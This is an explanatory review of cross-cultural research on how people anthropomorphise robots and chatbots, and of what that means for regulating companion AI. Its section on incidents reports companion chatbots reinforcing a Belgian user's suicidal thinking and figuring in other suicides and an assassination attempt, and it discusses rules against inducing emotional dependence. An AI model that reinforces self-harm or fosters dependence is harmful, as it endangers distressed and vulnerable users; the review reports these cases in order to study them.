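# How anthropomorphism of machines differs across cultures, and what that means for the regulation of companion AI

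## Anthropomorphism, companion AI and the question for regulators

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or consciousness, to nonhuman things. People do it to pets, storms and cars, and since the 1990s psychologists have studied how they do it to computers. It became a legal issue with the spread of companion AI, meaning AI products built or used for continuing emotional interaction such as friendship, romance or comfort. Since 2025 governments on several continents have written different rules for these products.

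A long-standing view in psychology and robotics holds that East Asians, especially the Japanese, see an inner life in machines more readily than Europeans or Americans do. If that is right, and if seeing a chatbot as human is part of what makes it dangerous, then a rule that suits California might not suit Japan. Both assumptions need evidence, and the evidence is hard to interpret because researchers have used "anthropomorphism" to mean several different things.

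### Believing, responding, approving

Believing that a chatbot is conscious is an example of what psychologists call mind attribution, which comes closest to anthropomorphism in the dictionary sense. How common it appears depends a lot on how researchers ask. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes and then rate it on five-point scales. About 68% rated it humanlike and 75% rated it conscious. When participants explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, they mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot took up their point of view (24%) and the speed of its replies (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. A person might think the chatbot conscious and still find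 its reply speed a more telling clue, but the gap suggests that many of the 75% were rating the quality of the conversation more than expressing a considered view about machine minds.

Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) attributed more moral capacity than mind to AI systems. They rated a Tesla Full Self-Driving car about equal to a chimpanzee as a moral agent, meaning something that can do right or wrong.

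People can respond socially to a machine without believing it is like a person. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then evaluate its performance. Those who gave their evaluation on the same computer were kinder than those who gave it on a different one, much as people are kinder when assessing a colleague face to face. When asked afterwards, participants denied having been polite to a machine. In a 2000 review of this work, Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation. They argued that people carry over habits from dealing with humans, without noticing and without thinking the computer is anything like a person.

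A user can grow attached to a chatbot while sincerely denying that it has feelings. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) report in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that users typically know the system is not a person even while they find the exchanges meaningful. One common legal remedy, a notice telling users that they are talking to an AI, therefore corrects a belief that most of them don't hold and may do little about their attachment.

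Approval is different again, since it concerns other people's relationships. Folk, Wu and Heine asked 675 university students about a hypothetical conversation with a chatbot and about someone else who bonds with one. According to their abstract, which the blog New Savanna (2025) reproduced, students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy the conversation more than students with a European background did, and were more approving of the other person's bond. But someone who regards the chatbot as an empty program could approve because they think private life is nobody else's business, while someone who thinks it is conscious could be appalled. A country's approval score is therefore weak evidence about how many of its people will get attached or hurt.

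### Why people see minds in machines

The standard account is the three-factor theory, which the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. It starts from the fact that everyone knows a lot about how humans work, mostly from being human, while most people know little about how chatbots work. When something unfamiliar behaves in complicated ways, people first interpret it as they would a human, then correct that interpretation if they know better and are motivated to. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's work, explains that eyes or a voice may be enough to bring the idea of a human to mind. Developers can provide such cues through humanlike design, meaning features added to make a system seem human, such as a name, warmth or informal speech.

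Two motives then affect how much people rely on the human model. The first, effectance motivation, is the need to understand and predict the thing in front of them. Treating a machine as if it wanted something is an easy way to guess what it will do next. The second, sociality motivation, is the need for company. Lonely people have more reason to see a machine as a companion and less reason to question that impression.

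Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested these factors in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, though only on simulated people. They ran 23,400 conversations in which one language model played a user, given one characteristic at a time, and another played the assistant. They then measured the share of the user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?" The overall share was about 34%. Describing the user as having an unmet need for company raised it by 10.2 percentage points, and a need to understand the assistant raised it by 7.6. Attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being abandoned, raised it most, by 13.4.

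The results for knowledge of AI were weaker. Low knowledge raised the share by less than five points, and the effect reversed in a check that excluded messages echoing the persona's own wording. Little experience with AI raised the share, but so did extensive experience, which the simple version of the theory does not predict. These results are not strong evidence about humans, because language models are trained on a great deal of psychology and may be reproducing its findings and theories. The effect of attachment anxiety also ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model played the user. Yan and colleagues offer the results as hypotheses for studies with real people.

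Culture could enter at each point, and the 2007 theory allows for it:

| Factor | What it means | Where culture could enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Which model, human or mechanical, comes to mind first | Religious ideas, fiction about robots, everyday experience with machines |
| Need to predict | How much the machine's unpredictability bothers the user | How much discomfort with uncertainty a society teaches |
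| Need for company | How much the user lacks human contact | Family structure, individualism, loneliness |

The most familiar cultural argument, which falls in the knowledge row, concerns animism, the belief that objects, places or natural things have a spirit or inner life. Several researchers have proposed that an animist history makes Koreans and Japanese more willing to attribute mental life to robots. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* treats this as a hypothesis to test, comparing Korean and Japanese participants with Germans and Americans.

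For the other rows, even the direction of the effect is unclear. Where close families are the norm, people might want less company from a chatbot, or those without a close family might find life harder to bear than they would elsewhere. The source of a difference also affects how long it will last. Religious habits change slowly, but unfamiliarity with chatbots can disappear in a couple of years, and a rule based on it would soon be out of date.

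### What counts as companion AI

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes companions from general assistants by purpose. A general assistant answers a question and the session ends, while a companion has a persistent character and an ongoing relationship with the user. Fraser and colleagues list the typical features of companions: expressions of affection, stored personal details about the user, and steady personality traits. Many products add a customisable avatar, romantic or sexual features, and unprompted messages. Psychologists usually call these products social chatbots.

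People's use of chatbots blurs the distinction between companions and assistants. ChatGPT and similar assistants also speak in the first person, which Fraser and colleagues think encourages anthropomorphism, and people confide in them. According to *Large Language Lovers* (2026), general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are gaining popularity for companionship over apps made for role-play. Some people in these relationships objected to the word "user" because they felt it belittled the relationship. Companions and assistants also increasingly run on the same architecture, so the technology doesn't clearly separate them. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it.

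Anyone drafting a law on companion AI has to define it, which is hard in practice. A definition based on the developer's intent excludes general assistants, even when a user falls in love with one, while a definition based on use may cover nearly every chatbot on the market. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that American states define these products differently, and that most limit their laws to bots with anthropomorphic features. A concept from psychology therefore now helps determine which products the laws cover.

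The best-known American products are Replika and Character.AI. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and is seeking a buyer. The company's notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), mentions "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The service was still running at that point, and *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？* (2026), a Chinese business article from DoNews, gives it about 12 million users. The leading Chinese products include Xingye and Maoxiang, which 钛媒体's *AI社交出海，中国团队又开始“整活”了* groups with Replika and Character.AI. Companion products come and go quickly. The Chinese game company miHoYo ended the online service of its companion product, Olivia Lin, 29 days after launch.

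South Korea's Zeta and Kyarapu, an app from the Japanese arm of the Korean company Wrtn, both make much of their money in Japan. In *被大厂叫停的AI社交，吸干了日本人的钱包*, the Chinese business writer 乌塔 (2026) puts Zeta's revenue at more than $26 million, with over 70% of it from Japan but only 29% of downloads. On those figures, a download in Japan brings in more than five times as much as one elsewhere. Kyarapu took in over $7 million from fewer than 830,000 downloads in about a year. SynClub, backed by the Chinese search company Baidu, also has a following in Japan. This spending doesn't prove a Japanese readiness to befriend machines, because a few devoted fans of fictional characters can account for a lot of it.

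### The incidents behind the first laws

Governments acted after several deaths and one attempted killing, which Fraser and colleagues compile. In December 2021 Jaswant Chail, an Englishman, tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with a Replika chatbot. In 2023 a Belgian father died by suicide after exchanges on the app Chai that reinforced his suicidal thinking. He had believed the chatbot was sentient and had asked it for moral advice about his anxiety over climate change. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide in 2024 after a long romantic exchange with a Character.AI persona. Adam Raine, an American teenager, died in 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, a general assistant, during a period of acute distress. Other families have sued Character.AI over suicides and self-harm among their teenage children, according to CBS News' *Character.ai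 files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

Regulators had treated companion chatbots as low-risk before these cases drew attention. Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025.

Fraser and colleagues call the cases sentinel events, meaning rare incidents that reveal a plausible way for serious harm to happen without establishing that companion AI generally causes it. They think such deaths are underreported because coroners and clinics seldom record whether the person had been talking to an AI. They apply OpenAI's figure of about 0.15% for suicidal thinking or intent to some 800 million users, and estimate that there are more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. This estimate indicates how much distress reaches one chatbot, but not how many of those people the chatbot helped or made worse.

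Every named person on the list lived in Europe or the United States, which may partly reflect where the researchers were looking. In East Asia, officials and the press focus on somewhat different concerns. The Korean news report *'관계형 AI'에 빠져든 1020… 과몰입·유해 대화 노출 주의보* (최 and 장, 2026) describes worry about teenagers and people in their twenties who spend long hours in these apps, encounter harmful content and come to rely on the apps too much. China's new rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence, defined as reliance that a user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships or harms wellbeing. CNA's *'Like my lover'* (2026) covered the rules as users said goodbye to their companions in July.

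### From culture to company decisions

The case for fitting companion AI rules to each culture depends on several claims, any of which could be false. Culture must affect how people perceive a chatbot, that perception must affect how attached they become, and the attachment must harm at least some of them. Lawmakers must then find a rule that reduces the harm. Finally, companies must respond by changing the product rather than leaving the market, relocating, or relabeling a companion as an assistant.

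In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that making a chatbot more humanlike led people to anthropomorphise it more, but did not reliably make them trust it more or engage with it longer. The effects varied by country, and the researchers conclude that governance should take account of culture instead of applying one standard everywhere.

Whether measured differences justify different rules depends largely on who the rules are for. Surveys compare national averages, but the laws mostly aim at children and people in crisis, and the average Japanese or German adult may be a poor guide to either group. A legislature might also write a distinctive rule simply because its voters approve or disapprove of relationships with AI companions. That is a respectable reason, but it rests on values. It does not require evidence that one population is more vulnerable than another, and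 such evidence would not count against it.

The other question is whether differing rules encourage jurisdiction shopping, in which a company chooses where to set up or launch in order to fall under the least restrictive rules. Legislators in American states alone introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so companies could have many sets of rules to choose from. How much a company gains depends on whether a law applies according to where the provider is or where its users are. A Korean rule that covered only users in Korea would leave most of Zeta's revenue untouched, and a Japanese rule would reach the app only if it applied to foreign providers.

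## Attitudes toward robots in East Asia, Europe and the United States

Most early research on culture and machines concerned robots, since few people had yet talked to a convincing chatbot. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies comparing countries have produced conflicting results on attitudes toward robots. The popular claim is that East Asians, especially the Japanese, are fond of robots while Westerners fear them, and the paper quotes a headline to that effect, "Why Japanese Love Robots (And Americans Fear Them)".

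China, Japan and South Korea are the first, second and fourth largest markets for industrial robots. But factories buy robots to save money or make up for a shortage of workers, so these rankings don't establish that people there are fonder of robots. To test that claim, researchers have to put the same questions to people in several countries, as they have done for about twenty years.

### The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale

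Researchers usually measure these attitudes with the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues published in Japan in 2004. Respondents rate their agreement with 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six statements concern dealing with a robot, such as feeling nervous about operating one in front of other people. Five concern robots' effects on society, such as a bad influence on children. Three concern robots with emotions, such as whether the respondent would find their company comforting. Researchers reverse the scores for favourable statements, so a higher number always means a more negative attitude, and usually report a separate score for each group of statements.

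The scale measures dislike and worry, not anthropomorphism. Someone could score very low because they regard robots as harmless appliances.

In *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) found that, contrary to stereotype, Japanese respondents worried more about robots' effects on society than Dutch or Chinese respondents did. The study had only 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese participants.

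Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007, online 2006), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave a scale of negative attitudes toward robots to 467 people from seven countries. They concluded that Americans had the most positive attitudes and that the Japanese were less positive than people assume. Later papers usually cite the study for this conclusion, but none of the gaps between the two countries was statistically significant in the pairwise tests. On dealing with robots, the Americans averaged 1.49 and the Japanese 1.75, with higher scores being more negative. The averages were 2.32 and 2.63 on social effects, and 2.77 and 2.84 on emotions. The Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans and the Chinese about dealing with robots. They had the most negative average of the seven countries only on emotions, where they differed significantly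 only from the Germans. The study is therefore decent evidence against a unique Japanese love of robots, but poor evidence that Americans like robots more than the Japanese do.

The sample was also skewed, because about half the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and these fans were more positive than the rest. They made up 60% of the Japanese group but only 38% of the German one, which may have made Japanese attitudes look more positive by comparison. The tables in the online version of the paper are also inconsistent, since the Japanese average for dealing with robots is lower than the averages of both subgroups that make it up. The better-supported finding is that, among the fans, those who had played with an Aibo were less negative about dealing with robots and about their social effects than those who hadn't, though owning one made no further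 difference.

More recent results with the same scale point weakly the other way. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments that 320 Dutch and Japanese people completed. In the first, the Japanese were less negative overall, averaging 38 against 44 for the Dutch on a scale from 14 to 70, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the second, the totals were almost identical. The countries differed on robots with emotions in the first experiment and on interacting with robots in the second. Neither experiment found a difference on the social effects of robots, which had seemed to worry the Japanese more than the Dutch in 2005.

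### Reactions that people may not report

A questionnaire captures only what people are able and willing to say about themselves. The Japanese know that their country has a reputation for loving robots, and some may answer accordingly. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, tried to get around this by adding implicit association tests to a questionnaire. In these tests, people use two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as they can. If they are slower when robots share a key with pleasant words than when humans do, researchers infer that they associate pleasant things more strongly with humans.

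MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 faculty members at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. The Japanese participants had far more experience of robots. The men reported 69% more encounters than the American men did, through reading, television, events and physical contact. The Japanese also said they felt slightly warmer toward robots. Among men, the averages on an 11-point scale were 0.94 in Japan and 0.42 in the United States, and both groups preferred people to robots. On an implicit test of pleasantness, the men of the two countries had identical scores and clearly preferred humans. In a second test, which used silhouettes of weapons, both faculties associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so somewhat more strongly. The researchers concluded that differences this small hardly amount to "robot mania" in Japan.

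Professors are an unusual group to generalise from, and 95% of the Osaka sample were men. The paper also acknowledges that implicit tests can pick up associations that a person has absorbed from films and news without agreeing with them. Still, Diana and colleagues obtained much the same result 14 years later when they compared Japan with the Netherlands. Participants in both countries showed a slight implicit preference for humans over robots, with no significant difference between the countries.

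Diana and colleagues also found that Dutch people with more negative scores on the questionnaire had a stronger implicit preference for humans, while among Japanese people the two measures were unrelated. Comparing national averages makes sense only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each country, a condition called measurement invariance. The missing relationship in Japan doesn't prove that the questionnaire violates this condition, but it is a reason to distrust a gap of a few tenths of a point between Japan and any other country.

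### Robots that look or act human

People may also picture different things when they read the word "robot", such as a robot dog or an android with skin and hair. The design matters under the uncanny valley hypothesis. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that robots become more appealing as they become more humanlike, until they are almost human and seem eerie.

In *Who like androids more*, Bartneck (2008) showed 18 pictures to 54 Americans and 58 Japanese, mostly students, and told them that all the pictures were of robots. The pictures showed toy robots, mechanical humanoids, androids, computer-generated women and real fashion models. On a seven-point scale, the Americans liked the faces slightly more overall, 4.55 against 4.27. The Japanese rated the toys and mechanical humanoids higher than the Americans did, while the Americans gave higher ratings to everything that looked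 nearly or fully human. The more human a face was, the less the Japanese liked it. Bartneck expected that the same study would probably give different results ten years later.

In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) report three experiments in which people saw a picture of a robot and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel interacting with it. Castelo and Sarvary reversed these ratings to produce a comfort score from 0 to 10.

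The first experiment varied physical human likeness, using 250 Americans and 143 Japanese. Each person saw one of three home robots: Jibo, Kuri or the android Nadine. A public database of robots rates their human likeness at about 1, 23 and 97 out of 100. The second experiment, with 200 Americans and 193 Japanese, kept Kuri and Nadine and added a photograph of the roboticist Nadine was modeled on. Some participants read that she was a human and others that she was a robot. Describing her as a robot let the experiment include a "perfect" android, which no company can yet build. The third, with 201 Americans and 202 Japanese, varied mental human likeness. Everyone saw Pepper, a customer-service robot, but half read that it could understand and express emotions and half that it could not.

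| Experiment | What people saw | Average comfort, Americans | Average comfort, Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| 1 | Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| 1 | Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| 2 | Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| 2 | Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| 2 | Woman described as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| 2 | Same woman described as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| 3 | Pepper without emotional abilities | 6.78 | 5.02 |
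| 3 | Pepper with emotional abilities | 5.86 | 5.64 |

In Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment, Japanese comfort fell significantly, from 6.97 with Kuri to 5.19 with Nadine, about half the American fall. The first experiment found no significant fall among the Japanese, but it had far fewer of them, and they took the survey in English. Castelo and Sarvary therefore overstate the results of these two experiments when they say that physical human likeness reduced comfort among Americans but not among the Japanese.

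Differences in how people use rating scales could account for part of this pattern. Researchers who compare surveys across countries have often noticed that Japanese respondents avoid the ends of the scale. In the second experiment, the Japanese averages span about two points and the American averages five, and the Japanese rated even the ordinary human woman closer to the middle than the Americans did. A general habit of moderate answers would make any effect look smaller in Japan.

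It would not explain the third experiment, where emotional abilities made Americans less comfortable with Pepper and the Japanese more comfortable, although the Japanese increase was significant only after adjusting for age and gender. This result has the most bearing on companion AI, which is built to express emotion. But the Japanese were no more comfortable than the Americans with the emotional Pepper (5.64 against 5.86), and the Americans were much more comfortable than the Japanese with the Pepper without emotions.

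Castelo and Sarvary think the Japanese react differently because they see more life in robots. In the third experiment, they asked people to rate from 0 to 10 whether robots have a soul, consciousness or a mind of their own. The Japanese averaged 2.93 for a soul, 3.24 for consciousness and 2.97 for a mind, while the Americans averaged 0.71, 1.38 and 2.25. Japanese participants who saw more life in robots also tended to be more comfortable with the emotional Pepper, though the correlation was modest (0.32 on one measure and 0.25 on the other). In the second experiment, the Japanese were lonelier, but loneliness did not predict comfort once other factors were in the analysis. Country still did, so seeing life in robots can't fully explain the difference. A mediation test, which checks whether a third variable accounts for a difference between groups, would have provided more direct evidence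 than these regressions and correlations.

The belief scores are also low. Japanese respondents, who averaged around 3 out of 10, mostly doubt that robots have souls, though less strongly than Americans do.

Bartneck's study and Castelo and Sarvary's contradict each other on which country is more at ease with androids. Bartneck's measured how much students liked several androids, while Castelo and Sarvary's measured online workers' unease with only one, Nadine. With so many differences, the two studies can't show whether Japanese attitudes changed in between. Other work doesn't resolve the contradiction. Castelo and Sarvary cite an earlier experiment in which Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with robots that had humanlike traits such as curiosity and friendliness. They also cite a survey in which the Japanese were more likely than Americans or Koreans to assume that robots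 have emotions and autonomy, which agrees with their own results on souls and consciousness.

### Korea, China and the spread within Europe

That survey also suggests that "East Asian" is a poor category, because its Korean and Japanese respondents differed. Evidence on Korea is thin. The MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution* presents South Korea as welcoming robots, and cites a study in which 92% of Koreans thought robots should have social roles, while 53% of Americans saw them as tools. Judging by the countries, this may be the survey of 73 Koreans, 99 Americans and 46 Turks included in *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), a review of 50 studies. If so, the 92% is based on only 73 people. It also concerns what robots should be for, and people can favour social roles for robots without liking existing ones.

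In their review, Lim and colleagues describe Koreans as generally receptive to robots. They cite a comparison of 75 people in which Korean parents were more willing than Japanese or Spanish parents to use tutoring robots for their children. They add that Koreans' greater knowledge of robots does not reliably lead to more positive attitudes.

In 2007 the Chinese respondents were significantly more negative about interacting with robots than the Japanese and American respondents. In an experiment that Lim and colleagues describe, Chinese students were more negative about robots than American students and less likely to take a robot's advice, however it spoke. Results from students twenty years ago may not reflect attitudes in China today, where the robot industry has grown enormously.

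Europe has much better data, but from surveys that cover only Europe. The largest recent one, Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), used 26,415 interviews across all 27 EU countries in April and May 2024. About 62% of respondents had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace and 32% a negative one, almost unchanged since the previous survey. The positive share was 86% in Denmark and 48% in Portugal and Greece. People were less enthusiastic about robots and AI outside work, where 48% wanted wider use and 43% did not. Most respondents (84%) thought the technologies need careful management. Because the questions put robots and AI together, they don't show how Europeans feel about robots alone, or about companions. But a gap of 38 percentage points between countries that share AI legislation makes it hard to speak of a single European attitude, or to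 compare one with an Asian attitude.

Direct comparisons between Japan and European countries give conflicting results on who is more positive about robots. In a small French and Japanese study from Lim's review, the French felt safer around robots and warmer toward them, but length of exposure to robots explained the difference, not nationality. *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction* (Kanya, 2024), a thesis from Vienna, found a cultural difference in how people perceived robots in service roles but did not confirm Japan's reputation as an especially robot-friendly country.

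The most recent comparison, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese a picture of an autonomous cleaning robot about a metre tall and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. Acceptance on a seven-point scale averaged 5.74 among the Germans and 5.44 among the Japanese. The Japanese reported more fear, more disgust and a greater sense of threat, but also expected to enjoy the encounter slightly more. The two groups were about equally interested in robots having human characteristics. Acceptance seemed to depend most directly on trust and fear in Japan, and on usefulness and interest in Germany.

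Most of these gaps could come partly from the tendency of Japanese respondents to give moderate answers, since their averages for acceptance, trust, fear and threat are all closer to the middle of the scale than the German ones. Both groups accepted the robot and neither was much afraid of it. The Germans also reported more experience with robots than the Japanese, which doesn't fit the old image of Japan as a place where ordinary people meet robots every day.

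### Small samples

Lim and colleagues concluded that Japan's supposed robot mania is "far from established" and that nationality is only one of many influences on attitudes toward robots, along with age, occupation and experience with them. They mainly criticized the studies' methods. Sample sizes ranged from a couple of people to more than 27,000, and one experiment on cultural differences compared a single Japanese participant with a single Chinese one. Researchers used different robots, questionnaires and statistical methods, and often had too few participants to detect the effects they were looking for.

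The gap in acceptance between the German and Japanese participants in Zeng and colleagues' study has an effect size (d) of about 0.2, meaning that the difference between the two group averages is about a fifth of the typical spread of individual scores. A study needs roughly 340 people per country to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, and Zeng and colleagues had about half as many. With 50 people per country, a study can reliably detect only gaps of more than half the typical spread. If the true differences between countries are small, most studies of that size will miss them, and those that do find a difference will tend to exaggerate it and will sometimes get its direction wrong. The contradictory results of the past twenty years are about what one would expect from such studies.

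Since 2005, studies with different measures and comparison countries have repeatedly failed to find that the Japanese are fonder of robots in general. There is less support for the opposite claim, that Americans are fonder, because it rests on differences that were small or not significant and that varied with the robot. A robot's design clearly affects attitudes, but the evidence conflicts on whether the Japanese or the Americans are more at ease with androids.

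The finding that Japanese people more readily see some inner life in robots looks more promising. It appeared in both of Castelo and Sarvary's experiments that measured it and in the earlier survey with Koreans and Americans. It is also closest to what anthropomorphism means. Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures, so a much better test would be a larger study that let people meet the robots and checked whether the questions work the same way in Japanese and English.

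Lim and colleagues also note that nearly all the research concerns neurotypical adults. It therefore offers little evidence about children and teenagers, including whether their attitudes differ between Japan and the United States.

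## Attitudes toward social chatbots, and reactions to real ones

Much of the disagreement about robots concerns what they look like. Social chatbots are mostly text, sometimes with a voice or a picture, so results for androids and robot dogs may not apply to them. Fewer researchers have compared countries' responses to chatbots than to robots, but they have used larger samples.

In the two most useful comparisons, Folk, Wu and Heine asked people about hypothetical conversations, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had people chat with GPT-4o. Read separately, the two papers could give opposite impressions of Japan.

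### Imagined conversations

Folk, Wu and Heine reported two studies in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* in 2025. The first involved 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent.

The students rated how much they would enjoy a "warm conversation" with a chatbot, a friend and a stranger. They then all read the same text exchange between "Participant A" and a partner. The researchers told some students that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. All the students then learned that Participant A felt very emotionally connected to the partner and could imagine a lasting friendship. Finally, they rated how much they approved of the interaction and how unnerved they felt.

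The version with a human partner serves as a baseline, because some people are wary of quick intimacy with anyone. Attitude toward chatbots is measured as the difference between responses to the two versions. The table shows how strongly each group favored humans over chatbots, as effect sizes (d).

| Preference for a human over a chatbot (d) | East Asian descent | European descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
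| Expected to enjoy a friend more | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Expected to enjoy a stranger more | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Approved more of a bond with a human | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Felt less unnerved by a bond with a human | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Every figure in the table favors humans. The East Asian students did not prefer chatbots to people, but they minded the substitution less.

The main analysis excludes about a quarter of the eligible students, who failed a check that asked whom Participant A had been talking to. More students failed in the human version, apparently because they thought the partner was a chatbot. When Folk, Wu and Heine included everyone who had failed the check, the cultural difference in approval was no longer significant, but the other differences held. Among the East Asian students, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot slightly more than those born there (d = 0.25). This is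 consistent with growing up in Canada making people less keen on the idea, although the researchers did not know which countries the students born elsewhere came from.

The second study surveyed 360 adults in the United States, 310 in Japan and 314 in China in their own languages. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses, meaning that they recorded them in advance. They expected both Asian groups to be more favorable than the Americans on all three outcomes.

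| Compared with Americans | Chinese | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected enjoyment of a chatbot, relative to people | Higher | Higher |
| Approval of someone's bond with a chatbot, relative to a human | Higher | No difference |
| Feeling unnerved by that bond, relative to a human | No significant difference | No difference |
| Tendency to anthropomorphize technology | Higher | Higher |

The Chinese participants expected to enjoy a chatbot more than a stranger, but less than a friend. They approved of the bond with a chatbot almost as much as the bond with a human (d = 0.18, not significant), while the Americans clearly preferred the bond with a human (d = 0.60). The Chinese participants also scored significantly higher than the Japanese on expected enjoyment and approval.

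The Japanese result is much weaker than the abstract by Folk, Wu and Heine suggests. The abstract says the second study gave similar evidence of cultural differences for Chinese and Japanese adults, but the Japanese differed from the Americans only in how much they expected to enjoy a chatbot. They lowered their ratings of a bond with a chatbot about as much as the Americans did.

Japanese participants were also both more unnerved and more approving than Americans, whether the partner was human or not. This combination is odd, and since it appeared with human partners too, it probably reflects how they read the story or used the scales more than what they think of chatbots.

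Most press coverage left out these details. Setionago (2025), in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, reported more positive attitudes among Chinese and Japanese adults but did not mention that Japanese and American adults did not differ in how they judged other people's bonds with chatbots.

Folk, Wu and Heine also tested whether anthropomorphism explained the differences. In the Canadian study, East Asian students scored higher on a general anthropomorphism scale, but this did not significantly account for their greater expected enjoyment. A single question from the scale, on how far the average robot has consciousness, did have a statistically significant effect. Judging by their coefficients, though, that belief explained only about a tenth of the difference between the groups, and the researchers picked the question after the full scale had failed.

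The second study supports the idea better. The researchers wrote a new eight-item scale about anthropomorphizing technology, and scores on it partly mediated the gap in expected enjoyment between Americans and each of the Asian groups. This held when the analysis also included animism, general anthropomorphism and exposure to advanced technology.

This is the most direct evidence that culture affects attitudes to chatbots through anthropomorphism, but it has two weaknesses. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the causation could run the other way, and liking the idea of chatting to a machine could make people more willing to attribute a mind to it. The researchers also used the American sample to help validate the scale, so it is uncertain whether the scale measures the same thing in all three languages.

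The mediation also covers only expected enjoyment. The abstract's claim that anthropomorphism explained the cultural differences is too strong for a partial effect on one outcome.

### Live conversations in ten countries

Folk, Wu and Heine avoided live conversations partly because ChatGPT was unavailable in China, and partly because a chatbot might speak some languages better than others. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used live conversations despite these problems, and had to drop a planned Chinese sample because people in China could not access the model. In August and September 2024 they collected responses from 100 people in each of nine countries and 200 in the United States, who chatted with the model in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food.

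Most participants found the chatbot humanlike, but the countries fell into two groups. In Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, the average rating was 3.98 on a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike). In the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, it was 3.29. This difference (an effect size of about 0.57) is much larger than the one between German and Japanese attitudes to cleaning robots.

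Japan and South Korea were not in the upper group, which counts against the idea that East Asian culture makes people see machines as human. The groups seem to divide more by national wealth than between East and West. Ratings correlated positively with a country's cultural distance from the United States (0.52), but with only ten countries the correlation was not significant.

The researchers noticed the two groups in the data rather than predicting them, and a split found that way tends to look sharper than it is. With 100 people, each country's average is uncertain by about a quarter of a point either way. The data can separate Indonesia and its neighbors in the ranking from the United States and its neighbors, but probably can't rank Japan against Germany or South Korea.

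Ratings also rose with age until roughly the late forties, judging by the published coefficients, and then fell. They did not differ between men and women, or between frequent and infrequent users of AI.

About 76% of participants said they would prefer a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used. This preference was stronger in countries culturally further from the United States.

### Making the chatbot more humanlike

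The second experiment tested how humanlike design affects people. The researchers recruited 400 people in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil) and told everyone they were talking to an AI. They created four versions of the chatbot by varying two features independently.

The chatbot's presentation and manner each had two versions. With the humanlike presentation, it had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent) and a human emoji, wrote informally with emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. With the machinelike presentation, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone. The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other was factual and kept to the task. The table shows how much more humanlike each combination was rated than the least humanlike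 one.

| | Factual manner | Sociable manner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machinelike presentation | Baseline | +0.18 |
| Humanlike presentation | +0.20 | +0.39 |

The two changes together raised the rating by about 0.4 points out of 5, little more than half the gap between the two groups of countries. They did not make the chatbot seem more intelligent, competent or conscious.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that the most humanlike version raised the humanlike rating significantly in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that humanlike design reliably increased anthropomorphism "across all sampled countries".

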